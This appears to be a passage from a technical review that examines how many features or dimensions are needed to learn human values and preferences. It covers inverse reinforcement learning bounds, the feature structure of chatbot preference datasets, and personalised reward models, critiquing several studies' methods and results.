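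This requirement is stricter than necessary. The sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so an error of 0.1 in every feature can change the total reward by at most 0.1. With 1,000 features, the straight-line distance would be about 3.2, but the reward would still be off by at most 0.1.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), obtain a bound without the factor of k:

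m ≥ (2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε′ is one third of ε, provided that the machine's other calculations are exact. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the two bounds give:

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 212 million | 1.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 350 billion | 3.2 million |

Going from ten features to 1,000 now multiplies the number of demonstrations by 1.8 instead of 177.

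Syed and Schapire's figure is lower because of the limit on the total weight, which Abbeel and Ng also assume. Syed and Schapire believe the lower figure applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm too. They also assume that no weight is negative, which means the machine knows whether each feature is good or bad. That assumption matters little, because a machine that doesn't know can include both the feature and its negative, which only about doubles k.

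That limit can be a problem when there are many values. If 1,000 features each have a weight of 0.001 and γ is 0.9, ignoring one of them loses at most 0.01 of total reward, so a machine could ignore ten and stay within an ε of 0.1. This loss is small if values add up, as both theorems assume, but it could be a disaster if Yudkowsky is right that a future without one important value might be worth almost nothing.

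### Knowing which features matter

Both theorems assume that the machine starts with the right features. More demonstrations won't make up for missing ones. Suppose the best weighted sum of the available features still differs from the true reward by up to 0.05 at each step. With γ at 0.9, Syed and Schapire's guarantee then weakens by 2 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 1, which is ten times the ε in the table. Since extra features require so few extra demonstrations, giving a machine thousands of candidate features would be safer than choosing only ten. Someone would still have to supply a way to measure each candidate, which is hard for a feature like honesty.

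The machine can also match the expert without learning what the expert values. If a doctor's answers are always both honest and kind, a machine can copy them without learning which quality the doctor values more, and it may go wrong when the two conflict. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the true reward.

Good features can sometimes replace demonstrations. Syed and Schapire built a driving game with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and specified that more of each was better. They then used demonstrations from a driver who went slowly, hit other cars and left the road. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied this driver and had 2.23 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions, and it did the same without any demonstrations.

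*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) studies features that humans would recognise. In its example, a robot is penalised for stealing candy and should learn from this not to hurt people either. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar. Predicting new cases from a list of preferences raised the same problem.

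Wynn and colleagues first ran simulations with 50 actions, each with a morality score. The learner had a fixed table of similarities between actions. In each round it chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on that action's score. They corrupted the table to varying degrees in over 2,300 runs. The closer the table was to the original, the fewer rounds the learner needed, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.74 for three types of learner. With a badly corrupted table, the learner did worse than one that ignored similarity.

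The simulations partly build in this result, because the original table was calculated from the morality scores. The team's experiments with human judgements are a fairer test. People rated 50 real descriptions of actions and judged how similar they were, while language models supplied the similarity tables for the learners. Learners whose tables were closer to people's judgements chose better actions, among the 25 they trained on and 25 new ones. This held for most of the ten qualities rated, but human-like similarities didn't significantly help learners predict how difficult new actions were.

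In the human experiments, every learner had the same number of rounds, so the results show that good features improve performance with a given amount of data, but not how much less data a learner needs with them. The results also don't show that there were few useful features, since a table of human similarity judgements can have many dimensions.

### What one comparison can reveal

The number of dimensions matters more when a machine learns from comparisons than when it learns from demonstrations, because a demonstration provides evidence about every feature at once, while a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information.

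Liu and colleagues explain that if the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, fitting a Bradley–Terry model is the same as running a logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. The learner has to estimate one weight per feature, or 768 weights with the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 with GPT-3. It can't learn the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair, such as politeness when both answers are always equally polite.

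In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a different model, the ideal-point model, in which each person has a favourite location in a space of options and tends to choose whichever option is closer to it. Suppose a woman has an ideal length for chatbot answers. If she prefers 100 words to 400, her ideal is below their midpoint, 250. If she then prefers 250 words to 50, it is above 150, so her two choices place it between 150 and 250 words.

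Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak studied ranking in such models in 2011, for cases where the learner already knows the distances between options. Geometry shows why a few comparisons can be enough to find a person's ranking. With 1,000 options on a line, the midpoints of the 499,500 pairs cut the line into at most 499,501 segments. All ideal points within a segment produce the same ranking of the options. If each question rules out half the remaining segments, 19 answers are enough to find the right segment and therefore the ranking.

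In two dimensions, each pair of options defines a line halfway between them, and these lines can cut the plane into about 125 billion regions. Telling that many regions apart takes at least 37 yes-or-no answers. The same reasoning gives a minimum for other numbers of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Minimum answers needed to guarantee the full ranking of 1,000 options |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 37 |
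| 10 | about 168 |
| No assumed structure | about 8,530 |

Fewer dimensions can therefore make preferences easier to learn if the learner knows where the options lie. The figures also assume that people never make mistakes. If someone picks the closer option only 73% of the time, each answer gives at most about 0.16 bits of information, and the learner needs at least six times as many answers.

### Sharing the work between people

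A learner usually has to work out where the options lie as well as what each person likes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, divide the problem into a shared map of the options and an ideal point for each person. They assume that each ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes. With five prototypes, a person's ideal point is therefore set by five weights that add up to 1.

Earlier work by Gregory Canal and colleagues had found that about D comparisons per person are enough, where D is the number of features in the language model, as long as the number of people is at least of the order of D². Chen and colleagues prove that their assumption reduces this to about K. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound implies that the comparisons needed from each of N people are proportional to

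(D² + KD + KN) / N

With 768 features and five prototypes, this gives:

| People | Relative number of comparisons per person |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 599 |
| 100,000 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 |

The numbers are useful only for comparing the rows, because they leave out constants that could be large. With 1,000 people, almost all of the 599 comparisons go towards learning the shared map, and only 5 go towards each person's own weights. K counts the factors on which people differ, so a small K reduces the comparisons needed for each added person but doesn't make the values they share any easier to learn.

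When the method predicts the choices of someone who wasn't in the original data, part of the error depends only on how many people were in that data, so asking the newcomer more questions can't reduce that part. In simulations, about 40 comparisons from a newcomer were enough to predict their choices roughly as well as those of the original participants. The proofs cover only a linear map and randomly chosen pairs, and the method can't properly represent someone whose ideal point lies outside the range of the prototypes. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on real preference data.

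### What would make the elbow a real test

Zarncke proposes measuring how many comparisons it takes before predictions of people's choices stop getting much more accurate. He expects this to happen near 150 comparisons for ten dimensions, and somewhere between O(k log k) and O(k²) comparisons for k dimensions.

The O notation leaves out a constant multiplier, so the formula doesn't predict a specific number of comparisons. If we set the constant to 1 and use natural logarithms, ten dimensions give between 23 and 100 comparisons, so 150 is outside the range. With the same constant, an elbow at 150 would fit anything from about 12 dimensions, using k², to about 40, using k log k. If the constant can vary, almost any result could count as a success.

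The curve of prediction error against number of comparisons may have no distinct elbow. In an ordinary logistic regression with k weights and plenty of data, the avoidable part of the error is roughly proportional to k/N, where N is the number of comparisons, so it roughly halves between 150 and 300 comparisons and again between 300 and 600. Where the curve seems to bend depends largely on how someone draws the graph.

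The curve also depends on the learner. A model with ten weights will stop improving once it has estimated them, however complicated the person's values are. A fair test would therefore need a flexible model, such as a neural network, as well as a simple one.

To make the hypothesis refutable, Zarncke would have to decide in advance what counts as levelling off, such as coming within one percentage point of the best achievable accuracy. Researchers could estimate the best achievable accuracy by asking people some of the questions twice. They could then simulate people whose values have 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 dimensions and who make mistakes at the same rate, and give the same learner the same number of answers from each. If the curve for real people looked like the one for 100 simulated dimensions, the claim that values have about ten dimensions would be wrong.

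## How many features explain choices between chatbot answers

Researchers can count the features that explain people's choices between chatbot answers more directly from records of those choices than from learning curves. They can look for features of an answer, such as its length or tone, that make people choose it, and then see how few of them predict most choices. Three recent studies arrived at 21 categories, 100 directions and 32 features. These are counts of different things, so they don't conflict.

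### Twenty-one categories of reasons

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, started with 33,000 of these conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had only one question and didn't end in a tie. The votes come without reasons, so the team showed the OpenAI model GPT-4o each pair of answers, told it which one had won, and asked for the most likely reasons for the vote.

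GPT-4o produced 4,469 different labels, such as "conciseness". The team had it merge similar labels until 230 categories remained, then kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the choices. Most choices fell into two categories. These were the most common:

| Category | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% |
| Thoroughness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 29% |
| Conciseness | 15% |
| Relevance | 15% |
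| Engagement | 11% |
| Innovation | 5% |

The number 21 depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 2% would have left 13 categories, and one of 5% would have left only these seven. The paper calls its categories a "canonical basis", but the members of a mathematical basis are independent, and this procedure doesn't ensure that the categories are. Thoroughness and conciseness, for example, could be opposite ends of one dimension.

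The paper's figure of more than 89% measures how much of the labelling the 21 categories cover, although the abstract describes it as the share of "preference variation across individuals" that they capture. The study never compares one voter with another, so it can't show how much of the variation between people the categories capture. Elsewhere, the paper describes the 89% as a share of the dataset and as a share of the 4,469 labels. The categories contain only 2,752 of those labels, or 62%, so the 89% probably gives more weight to labels that GPT-4o used often.

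GPT-4o's reasons are also guesses, and such guesses can be wrong. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from a dataset in which annotators explained their choices. Someone had written "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One chatbot asked them to rephrase this in English, while the other gave a longer reply and asked what the two words meant. The annotator chose the longer reply because they found the shorter one snarky and dismissive, but an outsider might assume they chose it because it was more detailed. In the Chatbot Arena study, the instructions asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons, which probably made it less likely to suggest moral ones.

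Vodrahalli and colleagues checked GPT-4o's guesses with 50 people, who each saw 20 pairs of answers and tried to explain why one had won. They could tick any of five suggested reasons, one of which was GPT-4o's for that pair, or "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. The team concludes that the categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. But these people were also guessing at someone else's reasons, and the list always included a plausible one.

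Training experiments give better evidence that some of the categories are real. The team trained two small language models on the choices in each category. After training on the "concise" choices, one model's answers became about 60% shorter. An automated judge scored the models on the quality each category describes. The scores rose significantly in 14 of the 42 combinations of model and category and fell in three. One of the falls was for clarity, a category that combines 474 of the original labels and may be too varied to count as one feature.

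### Directions along which answers vary

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for dimensions without naming any reasons for the choices. They use the numerical features that a language model computes for each answer (2,048 in Google's Gemma 2B). For each of 550,000 comparisons, some judged by a GPT model instead of a person, they subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. They then apply PCA to the differences and treat each principal component as a separate reward. They call the result a decomposed reward model, and use only the first 100 components because adding more didn't improve their results.

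It isn't obvious that the directions along which answers vary most should be the ones people care about. Luo and colleagues' argument for a connection starts from the Bradley–Terry model. Let z be the list of differences for one comparison and w the list of weights on the features. The difference between the two answers' scores is then w·z, which multiplies each entry in z by its weight and adds up the results. If P is the probability of the recorded choice, training looks for weights that make log P as high as possible on average, with a penalty for large weights. When w·z is small,

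log P ≈ −log 2 + (w·z)/2 − (w·z)²/8

Luo and colleagues first centre the differences so that they average zero, which makes the middle term disappear. The last term depends on the variance along w, which PCA also measures. Maximising the expression therefore gives an equation of the same form as the one that defines principal components.

Luo and colleagues describe the relationship as approximate, but it is weaker than that suggests. The last term has a minus sign, so among weights of a given size, the best direction would be the one along which the differences vary least. PCA puts the direction of greatest variation first. The term that centring removes is also the one that shows how chosen answers typically differ from rejected ones. Suppose we record two features in four comparisons, as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's:

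| Comparison | Length | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +1 |
| 2 | −10 | +1 |
| 3 | +10 | +1 |
| 4 | −10 | +1 |

The kinder answer always wins, and length makes no difference. But centring turns every entry for kindness into zero, so PCA finds only length.

In practice, the method works better than we would expect from this argument. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the first component alone picked the better answer 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary reward trained on the same data. One likely reason is that this version of Gemma was already a reward model, so its features probably vary most along directions that separate good answers from bad ones. Other components seemed to specialise. In comparisons about humour, the best component was right 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the ordinary reward.

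But Luo and colleagues picked that component out of 100 after seeing the scores, and each category had little more than 80 comparisons. If all 100 components had predicted choices at random, we would expect the best to get about 65% right. Luck can't explain a score of 96.4%, but it makes smaller advantages unreliable, such as 88.5% against 81.7% for linguistic creativity.

A fairer test used five examples of each quality to set the weight of each of 100 directions. The table shows average accuracy across five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour. Luo and colleagues tried two kinds of random direction, and the middle row shows the better of the two results for each model.

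| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, without the examples | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The principal components did best, but random directions gave 72% of the improvement with Gemma and 36% with Llama. Much of the benefit seems to come from using a few examples to combine many directions. A learner could get that benefit even if people's preferences were unrelated to these particular components.

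### Thirty-two features and how well they predict

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) also starts from numerical differences between two answers, but looks for features that people can name. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct a long list of numbers from a few active features. In this case the list has 1,536 numbers, and the autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair of answers.

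A language model then looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and suggests a name for it, such as "uses emojis". The team tests each name on 300 other pairs and discards it if it doesn't fit. About 20 of the 32 features passed this test on average. With PCA instead of the autoencoder, only about five did. Principal components may therefore be useful for prediction without matching any quality people would recognise.

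The team compared the features' predictions of people's choices with those of a "black-box" reward model, which can use anything in the text, though people can't see what it uses. They measured accuracy by AUC. Suppose we pick two pairs of answers at random, pair A from those where someone chose the first answer and pair B from those where someone chose the second. AUC is the probability that the model gives the first answer a higher chance of being chosen in pair A than in pair B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

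The results below cover five datasets. In the Reddit data, upvotes on comments stand in for choices. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

| Dataset | AUC with 32 features | AUC of black-box model | Share of black-box gain over chance |
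|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

This is the best evidence of the three that a few features can explain much of what people choose, but the average of 67% covers a wide range of results. One reason for the range can be seen in HH-RLHF, where many people asked for something harmful. Whether a refusal is a good answer depends on the request, and the features describe only the answers. Having too few features isn't the only problem there, because even the full list of 1,536 numbers reached an AUC of only 0.647, and adding information about how each answer related to its prompt raised this to 0.674.

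The researchers used 32 features. They also tried 16, 64 and 128, and found that using more than 32 didn't improve predictions. But with 128 features, the number of distinct features they could name in Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72, so the answers differ in many more ways than a model needs to predict people's choices. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so we can't learn much from the results about how much people care about accuracy.

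Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, which allowed a better check than asking outsiders to guess. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

The team also showed that a single feature can affect what a reward model learns. In Chatbot Arena, the strongest feature was refusing a request, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many of these cases, the other chatbot had written something sexual or harmful. The team reversed 1,000 of these choices and retrained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its performance on other tasks didn't measurably decline.

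### Features that change sign

Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset, so the 32 features differ between datasets. To compare datasets, they used a language model to check 10,000 pairs from each for 12 general features. Some features had similar effects in every dataset, but others helped an answer in one and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF, and a critical stance that emphasised harms helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

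Developers often combine such datasets to train one reward model. Opposite preferences about jokes can then cancel out, as they do in pooled choices from two groups that disagree. Five datasets with separate weights for 32 shared features would need 160 weights, unless the learner had information about how the setting changes them.

The reversals may reflect differences in context rather than in people's values. Someone may enjoy a joke from a stranger on Reddit but dislike one in reply to a question about an illness. Vodrahalli and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single dataset, where humour and engagement were almost absent from the reasons for choices about computer science but mattered more in questions about the arts.

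A feature that predicts choices may not be something people value or dislike in itself, either. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that people were rejecting advice they hadn't asked for. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing answer told them to consider renting or buying second-hand. Widespread hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability itself, even in answers to a question about reducing pollution.

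### Values on which the answers hardly differ

All three studies can detect a preference for a feature only if the answers being compared differ in that feature. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters using the two axes that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and prepared three answers to each. For most prompts, two of these represented opposite ends of one axis, and the third was balanced. A fourth answer came from an ordinary language model. About 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each chose between the answers to 20 prompts.

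The team then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge which values each answer expressed. GPT-4o had agreed with 80% to 91% of the team's labels for the prepared answers. People's choices were spread widely over both axes in every country, with most people near the middle. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their range included only 41% of the people surveyed. The answers leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

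Datasets of choices usually contain independent answers, so that one answer has no influence on the next. When a model wrote four answers in this way, at least one of them expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, because

1 − (1 − 0.04)⁴ ≈ 0.15

Raising the figure to 60% would then take about 23 answers to each prompt, more than most people would want to read. Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably help, because a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways.

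Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They achieve this by asking a model to write all four answers at once and telling it that they should "represent diverse values". The model can take its earlier answers into account as it writes the later ones. If the first reply to a grieving person is secular, for example, the second might offer religious comfort. The instruction doesn't mention any particular value, but it greatly increased how often a set of four included the less common ones:

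| At least one of four answers expresses | Independent answers | Negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Survival values | 30% | 53% |

To see whether this affects learning, the team took prompts from PRISM and replaced the human annotators with GPT-4o, which always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. They then trained models on its choices. With independent answers, the trained models expressed the value more strongly than the originals only about half the time, as if they had learned nothing, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated answers from a single model, the figure rose to between 70% and 90%. GPT-4o also judged the results, so its errors could affect both stages, but it played the same role with every set of answers. The earlier failures therefore came mainly from the answers,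 which differed too little on the value for even a consistent annotator to teach it to a model.

The team used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Its annotators had the same instructions as PRISM's, to start conversations about values, but Movva and colleagues found different kinds of features in the two datasets. The features in PRISM mostly concern style and whether the chatbot would discuss a subject like abortion. The features in Community Alignment concern what the answers recommend. One of these, recommending traditional choices that respect authority, raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 17 points. Of the features that Movva and colleagues could name, 29 of 31 predicted people's choices in Community Alignment, compared with 13 of 23 in PRISM. Community Alignment's larger size may explain part of that gap, because it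 makes small effects easier to detect.

The number of features found in Chatbot Arena or PRISM is therefore probably lower than the number of things people care about. Negatively correlated sampling reveals more preferences, but it may also have produced the misleading result about sustainability. A model that has to express diverse values will sometimes bring one up where it doesn't belong, and people may reject the answer because it is irrelevant. Researchers could test whether people dislike the value itself or only its irrelevance by choosing prompts to which the value is clearly relevant.

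Even when chatbots' answers vary, people's choices between them won't reveal a principle that every chatbot already follows. Bell and colleagues found signs of this gap when they compared people's reasons for choosing particular answers with other people's general statements about how AI should behave. The reasons were mostly about direct and helpful answers, while fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements.

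## Whether differences between individuals reduce to a few weights

The features that predict choices between chatbot answers describe average preferences, and individuals may weigh them very differently. If a few weights per person captured those differences, a chatbot could adapt to someone new after a handful of comparisons. So far, the evidence for this is much stronger for simulated users than for real people.

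### Shared scores and personal weights

Low-rank personalisation starts from the list of features, e, that a language model computes for each answer. A table V, called the basis, turns these features into K scores. Everyone shares the same basis, but each user u has their own K weights, w_u, which say how much each score counts for them. The user's reward for an answer is

r_u = e · V · w_u

With 4,096 features, 1,000 users and K = 8, the basis and the weights contain 40,768 numbers. Giving every user a separate weight on each feature would take about 4.1 million.

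Suppose there are two scores, which happen to measure detail and warmth. Answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, while answer B scores 1 and 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two users with different weights choose differently:

| User | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 80% |
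| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 40% |

To fit a new user, the learner keeps the basis fixed and looks for the weights that make the user's choices most probable. Suppose Cara makes three choices. The answer she picks has 2 points more detail and 1 less warmth than its rival in the first, 1 less detail and 2 more warmth in the second, and 1 more detail and 2 less warmth in the third. If her two weights add up to 1, the probabilities of her choices are:

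| Weight on detail | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 80% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 19% |

The weight on detail that best fits Cara's choices is 0.8. If she had made only the third choice differently, the best fit would have been about 0.3, so a few comparisons give a very rough estimate.

### Results with real and simulated users

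*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. PAL, Chen and colleagues' method, which in theory needs fewer comparisons per person, instead places each user between a few prototypes. The table shows how often each method predicted the option the user preferred. The users in the first four rows were not in the original training data.

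| Method and data | Source of the preferences | Without personal weights | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 20 real annotators | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe, PRISM | 643 real people | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| PAL, Reddit summaries | A rule about length | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| PAL, Pick-a-Filter | A rule about colour | 75.4% | 95.2% |

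The largest gains come from preferences that researchers constructed. Each simulated user in PersonalLLM has a reward that is a weighted sum of the scores from ten existing reward models, so a few weights must describe how users differ. In PAL's Reddit test, most users always prefer the longer summary and the rest always prefer the shorter one. For Pick-a-Filter, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images and had one group prefer red tones and the other blue. These tests show that the methods can find simple disagreements when they exist, but not that real people's disagreements are this simple.

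Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on real people's choices between computer-generated images. It predicted 70.5% of them, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model. But a version with a single prototype, which treats everyone alike, also beat the earlier model, so the improvement is little evidence about individual differences. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators make such datasets too uniform.

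Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, came closer to testing this with real users. They learned their basis from 84 simulated users, each a language model playing someone with two traits, such as preferring short answers. They then asked 28 volunteers to make 15 comparisons each and used the results to personalise GPT-4o's answers. In 15 further comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

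This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the personal weights were responsible. If most volunteers liked shorter answers, for example, shortening everyone's answers might have worked as well. Showing each volunteer some answers personalised for somebody else would have tested this.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that using more than six base rewards brought little improvement on PRISM. This result doesn't measure how many dimensions PRISM's participants differ on. The method needs many people to judge the same answers, which PRISM's participants didn't do, so the team had language models supply 50 judgements per prompt. The learner also had only 40 answers from each user, which limited how many weights it could estimate.

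LoRe was tested on real people twice. On the Reddit summaries, 50 comparisons from each new user improved accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. On PRISM, fewer than four comparisons per user seemed to improve it by 10 points, which is surprising because so few comparisons can reveal little about a person.

### A formatting error in LoRe's code

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran the code that Bose and colleagues had released and found that it stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list. The rejected answers therefore reached the language model with square brackets and quotation marks. A learner could pick the chosen answer by avoiding the brackets, without learning anything about people's preferences. Testing on new comparisons didn't expose the error, because those had the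 brackets too.

With the error, accuracy on new comparisons was about 98%. It fell to about 59% after Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way and removed 151 turns that had no rejected answer. That was no better than the original reward model's accuracy before any training on these people's choices.

They corrected a second error. The code was supposed to keep the basis close to the direction the original reward model uses to score answers, but it used an unrelated set of numbers from inside the network instead.

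Bose and colleagues published an accuracy of 71.0% for PRISM, not 98%, so it is unclear how much the bug affected their result. But Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, report that it did affect the published figures. The 10-point gain is therefore not good evidence that a few weights capture real differences. Eldagla and colleagues didn't repeat the Reddit experiment.

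### Separating what people share from how they differ

Even a correct result for LoRe would be hard to interpret, because each person's weights mix what everyone likes with what is particular to that person. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, separates the two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's departure from it. Multiplying the basis by w̄ gives the shared direction, which is a single reward for the whole population. Setting every δ_u to zero and measuring the change in accuracy shows how much the personal part contributes.

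The method also allows negative weights, so even with a single score, one person can like what another dislikes. Under LoRe's rules, everyone's weight on that score would have to be 1, so everyone would rank the answers identically.

Eldagla and colleagues applied the method to 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, about half of whom had made more than 225 comparisons. The original reward model predicted 64% of new choices, the corrected version of LoRe 61%, and the new method 67%. LoRe got 99.5% of its training comparisons right, which suggests that it had memorised them.

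All of the new method's improvement came from the shared direction. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. The training penalises large personal departures from the shared direction, which could have hidden real differences between annotators, but removing that penalty did not change the result. Personal weights also did not help for the 37 annotators with at least 250 comparisons each.

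The team then learned the basis and the shared direction from 140 of the annotators and fitted personal weights for the other 60:

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared direction only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal weights never helped, and with five or ten comparisons they seem to have fitted noise. They gave no reliable gain on PRISM either. In both datasets, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as a direction fitted to somebody else.

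A method that could never detect personal differences would give the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on 60 artificial users who liked and disliked different combinations of ten qualities. The users judged answers from the same pool, and some users disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the pairs. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

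They also added an artificial disagreement to the real PRISM answers, in which two groups of users wanted opposite things. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect a strong disagreement even with as little data as PRISM provides.

### What the missing gains mean

The planted disagreements were simple and strong, and real ones may be weaker or take another form. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these data. PRISM has only about a tenth as many comparisons per person as their Community Alignment sample. They also took all their features from one language model, so if those features don't represent some quality that people disagree about, more comparisons won't help. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own planted preferences.

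Accuracy can also fail to reflect real differences. If one person cares slightly about detail and another cares a great deal, both will usually pick the more detailed of two otherwise similar answers. Their different weights affect their choices only when detail conflicts with something else they value. Disagreements also stay hidden if the answers on offer hardly differ in the relevant quality.

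The shared direction was wrong about a third of the time, so the results don't show that people agree. The errors could come from careless choices, from preferences that depend on the question, or from personal tastes that a weighted sum can't express. The results also don't establish how many dimensions people differ on, because that would require finding reliable differences first.

Movva and colleagues found a reliable difference between annotators in Community Alignment. They looked for features whose effect on choices varied from person to person, and the effect of using paragraphs or bulleted lists varied almost twice as much as that of any other feature. Most people preferred lists, but the team estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs.

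They then fitted one average model to the half of the annotators who had contributed least. For each of the other annotators, they used up to 16 conversations to adjust that person's weight on paragraphs. With 16 conversations, this raised AUC, their measure of how well the model predicts choices, by up to 1.1%. The gain was statistically significant and grew with the number of conversations.

This is compatible with the result of Eldagla and colleagues. Movva and colleagues knew which feature to personalise and estimated only one number for each person, while Reward Basis Decomposition involved finding the relevant directions and estimating several weights per person. Together, the two studies suggest that individual differences in these data are real but small, and that the clearest one concerns formatting, which few people would call a value.

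The best test with real people is Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, who invited PRISM's participants back two years later. Each of the 530 who returned, from 52 countries, talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- a generic Llama model
- a Llama model whose prompt described the participant
- the generic model with further training on all PRISM participants' choices
- the generic model with further training and a personal component, made by combining shared parts with that participant's own weights

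Participants preferred both further-trained models to the other two. But the personal component brought only marginal gains over training on everyone's choices, so most of the benefit came from what participants had in common. Some people's tastes may have changed in two years, which would make their old weights less useful, but this was still a direct test of whether people prefer a chatbot fitted to their own earlier choices.

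Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Overall, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in roughly the same order as the real participants did, but they predicted individual people's judgements poorly and differed much less from one another. This is a reason to be cautious about results from simulated users, including those in the work on reward factorisation.

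### Why a useful component may not be a value

Suppose a future study found that eight personal weights greatly improved predictions. It still wouldn't follow that the eight scores corresponded to eight values. The basis can be rotated, like the factors in a survey, without changing any prediction. If R is any K × K table that has an inverse, then

(V · R) · (R⁻¹ · w_u) = V · w_u

so the new basis V · R and the new weights R⁻¹ · w_u give every answer the same reward as before.

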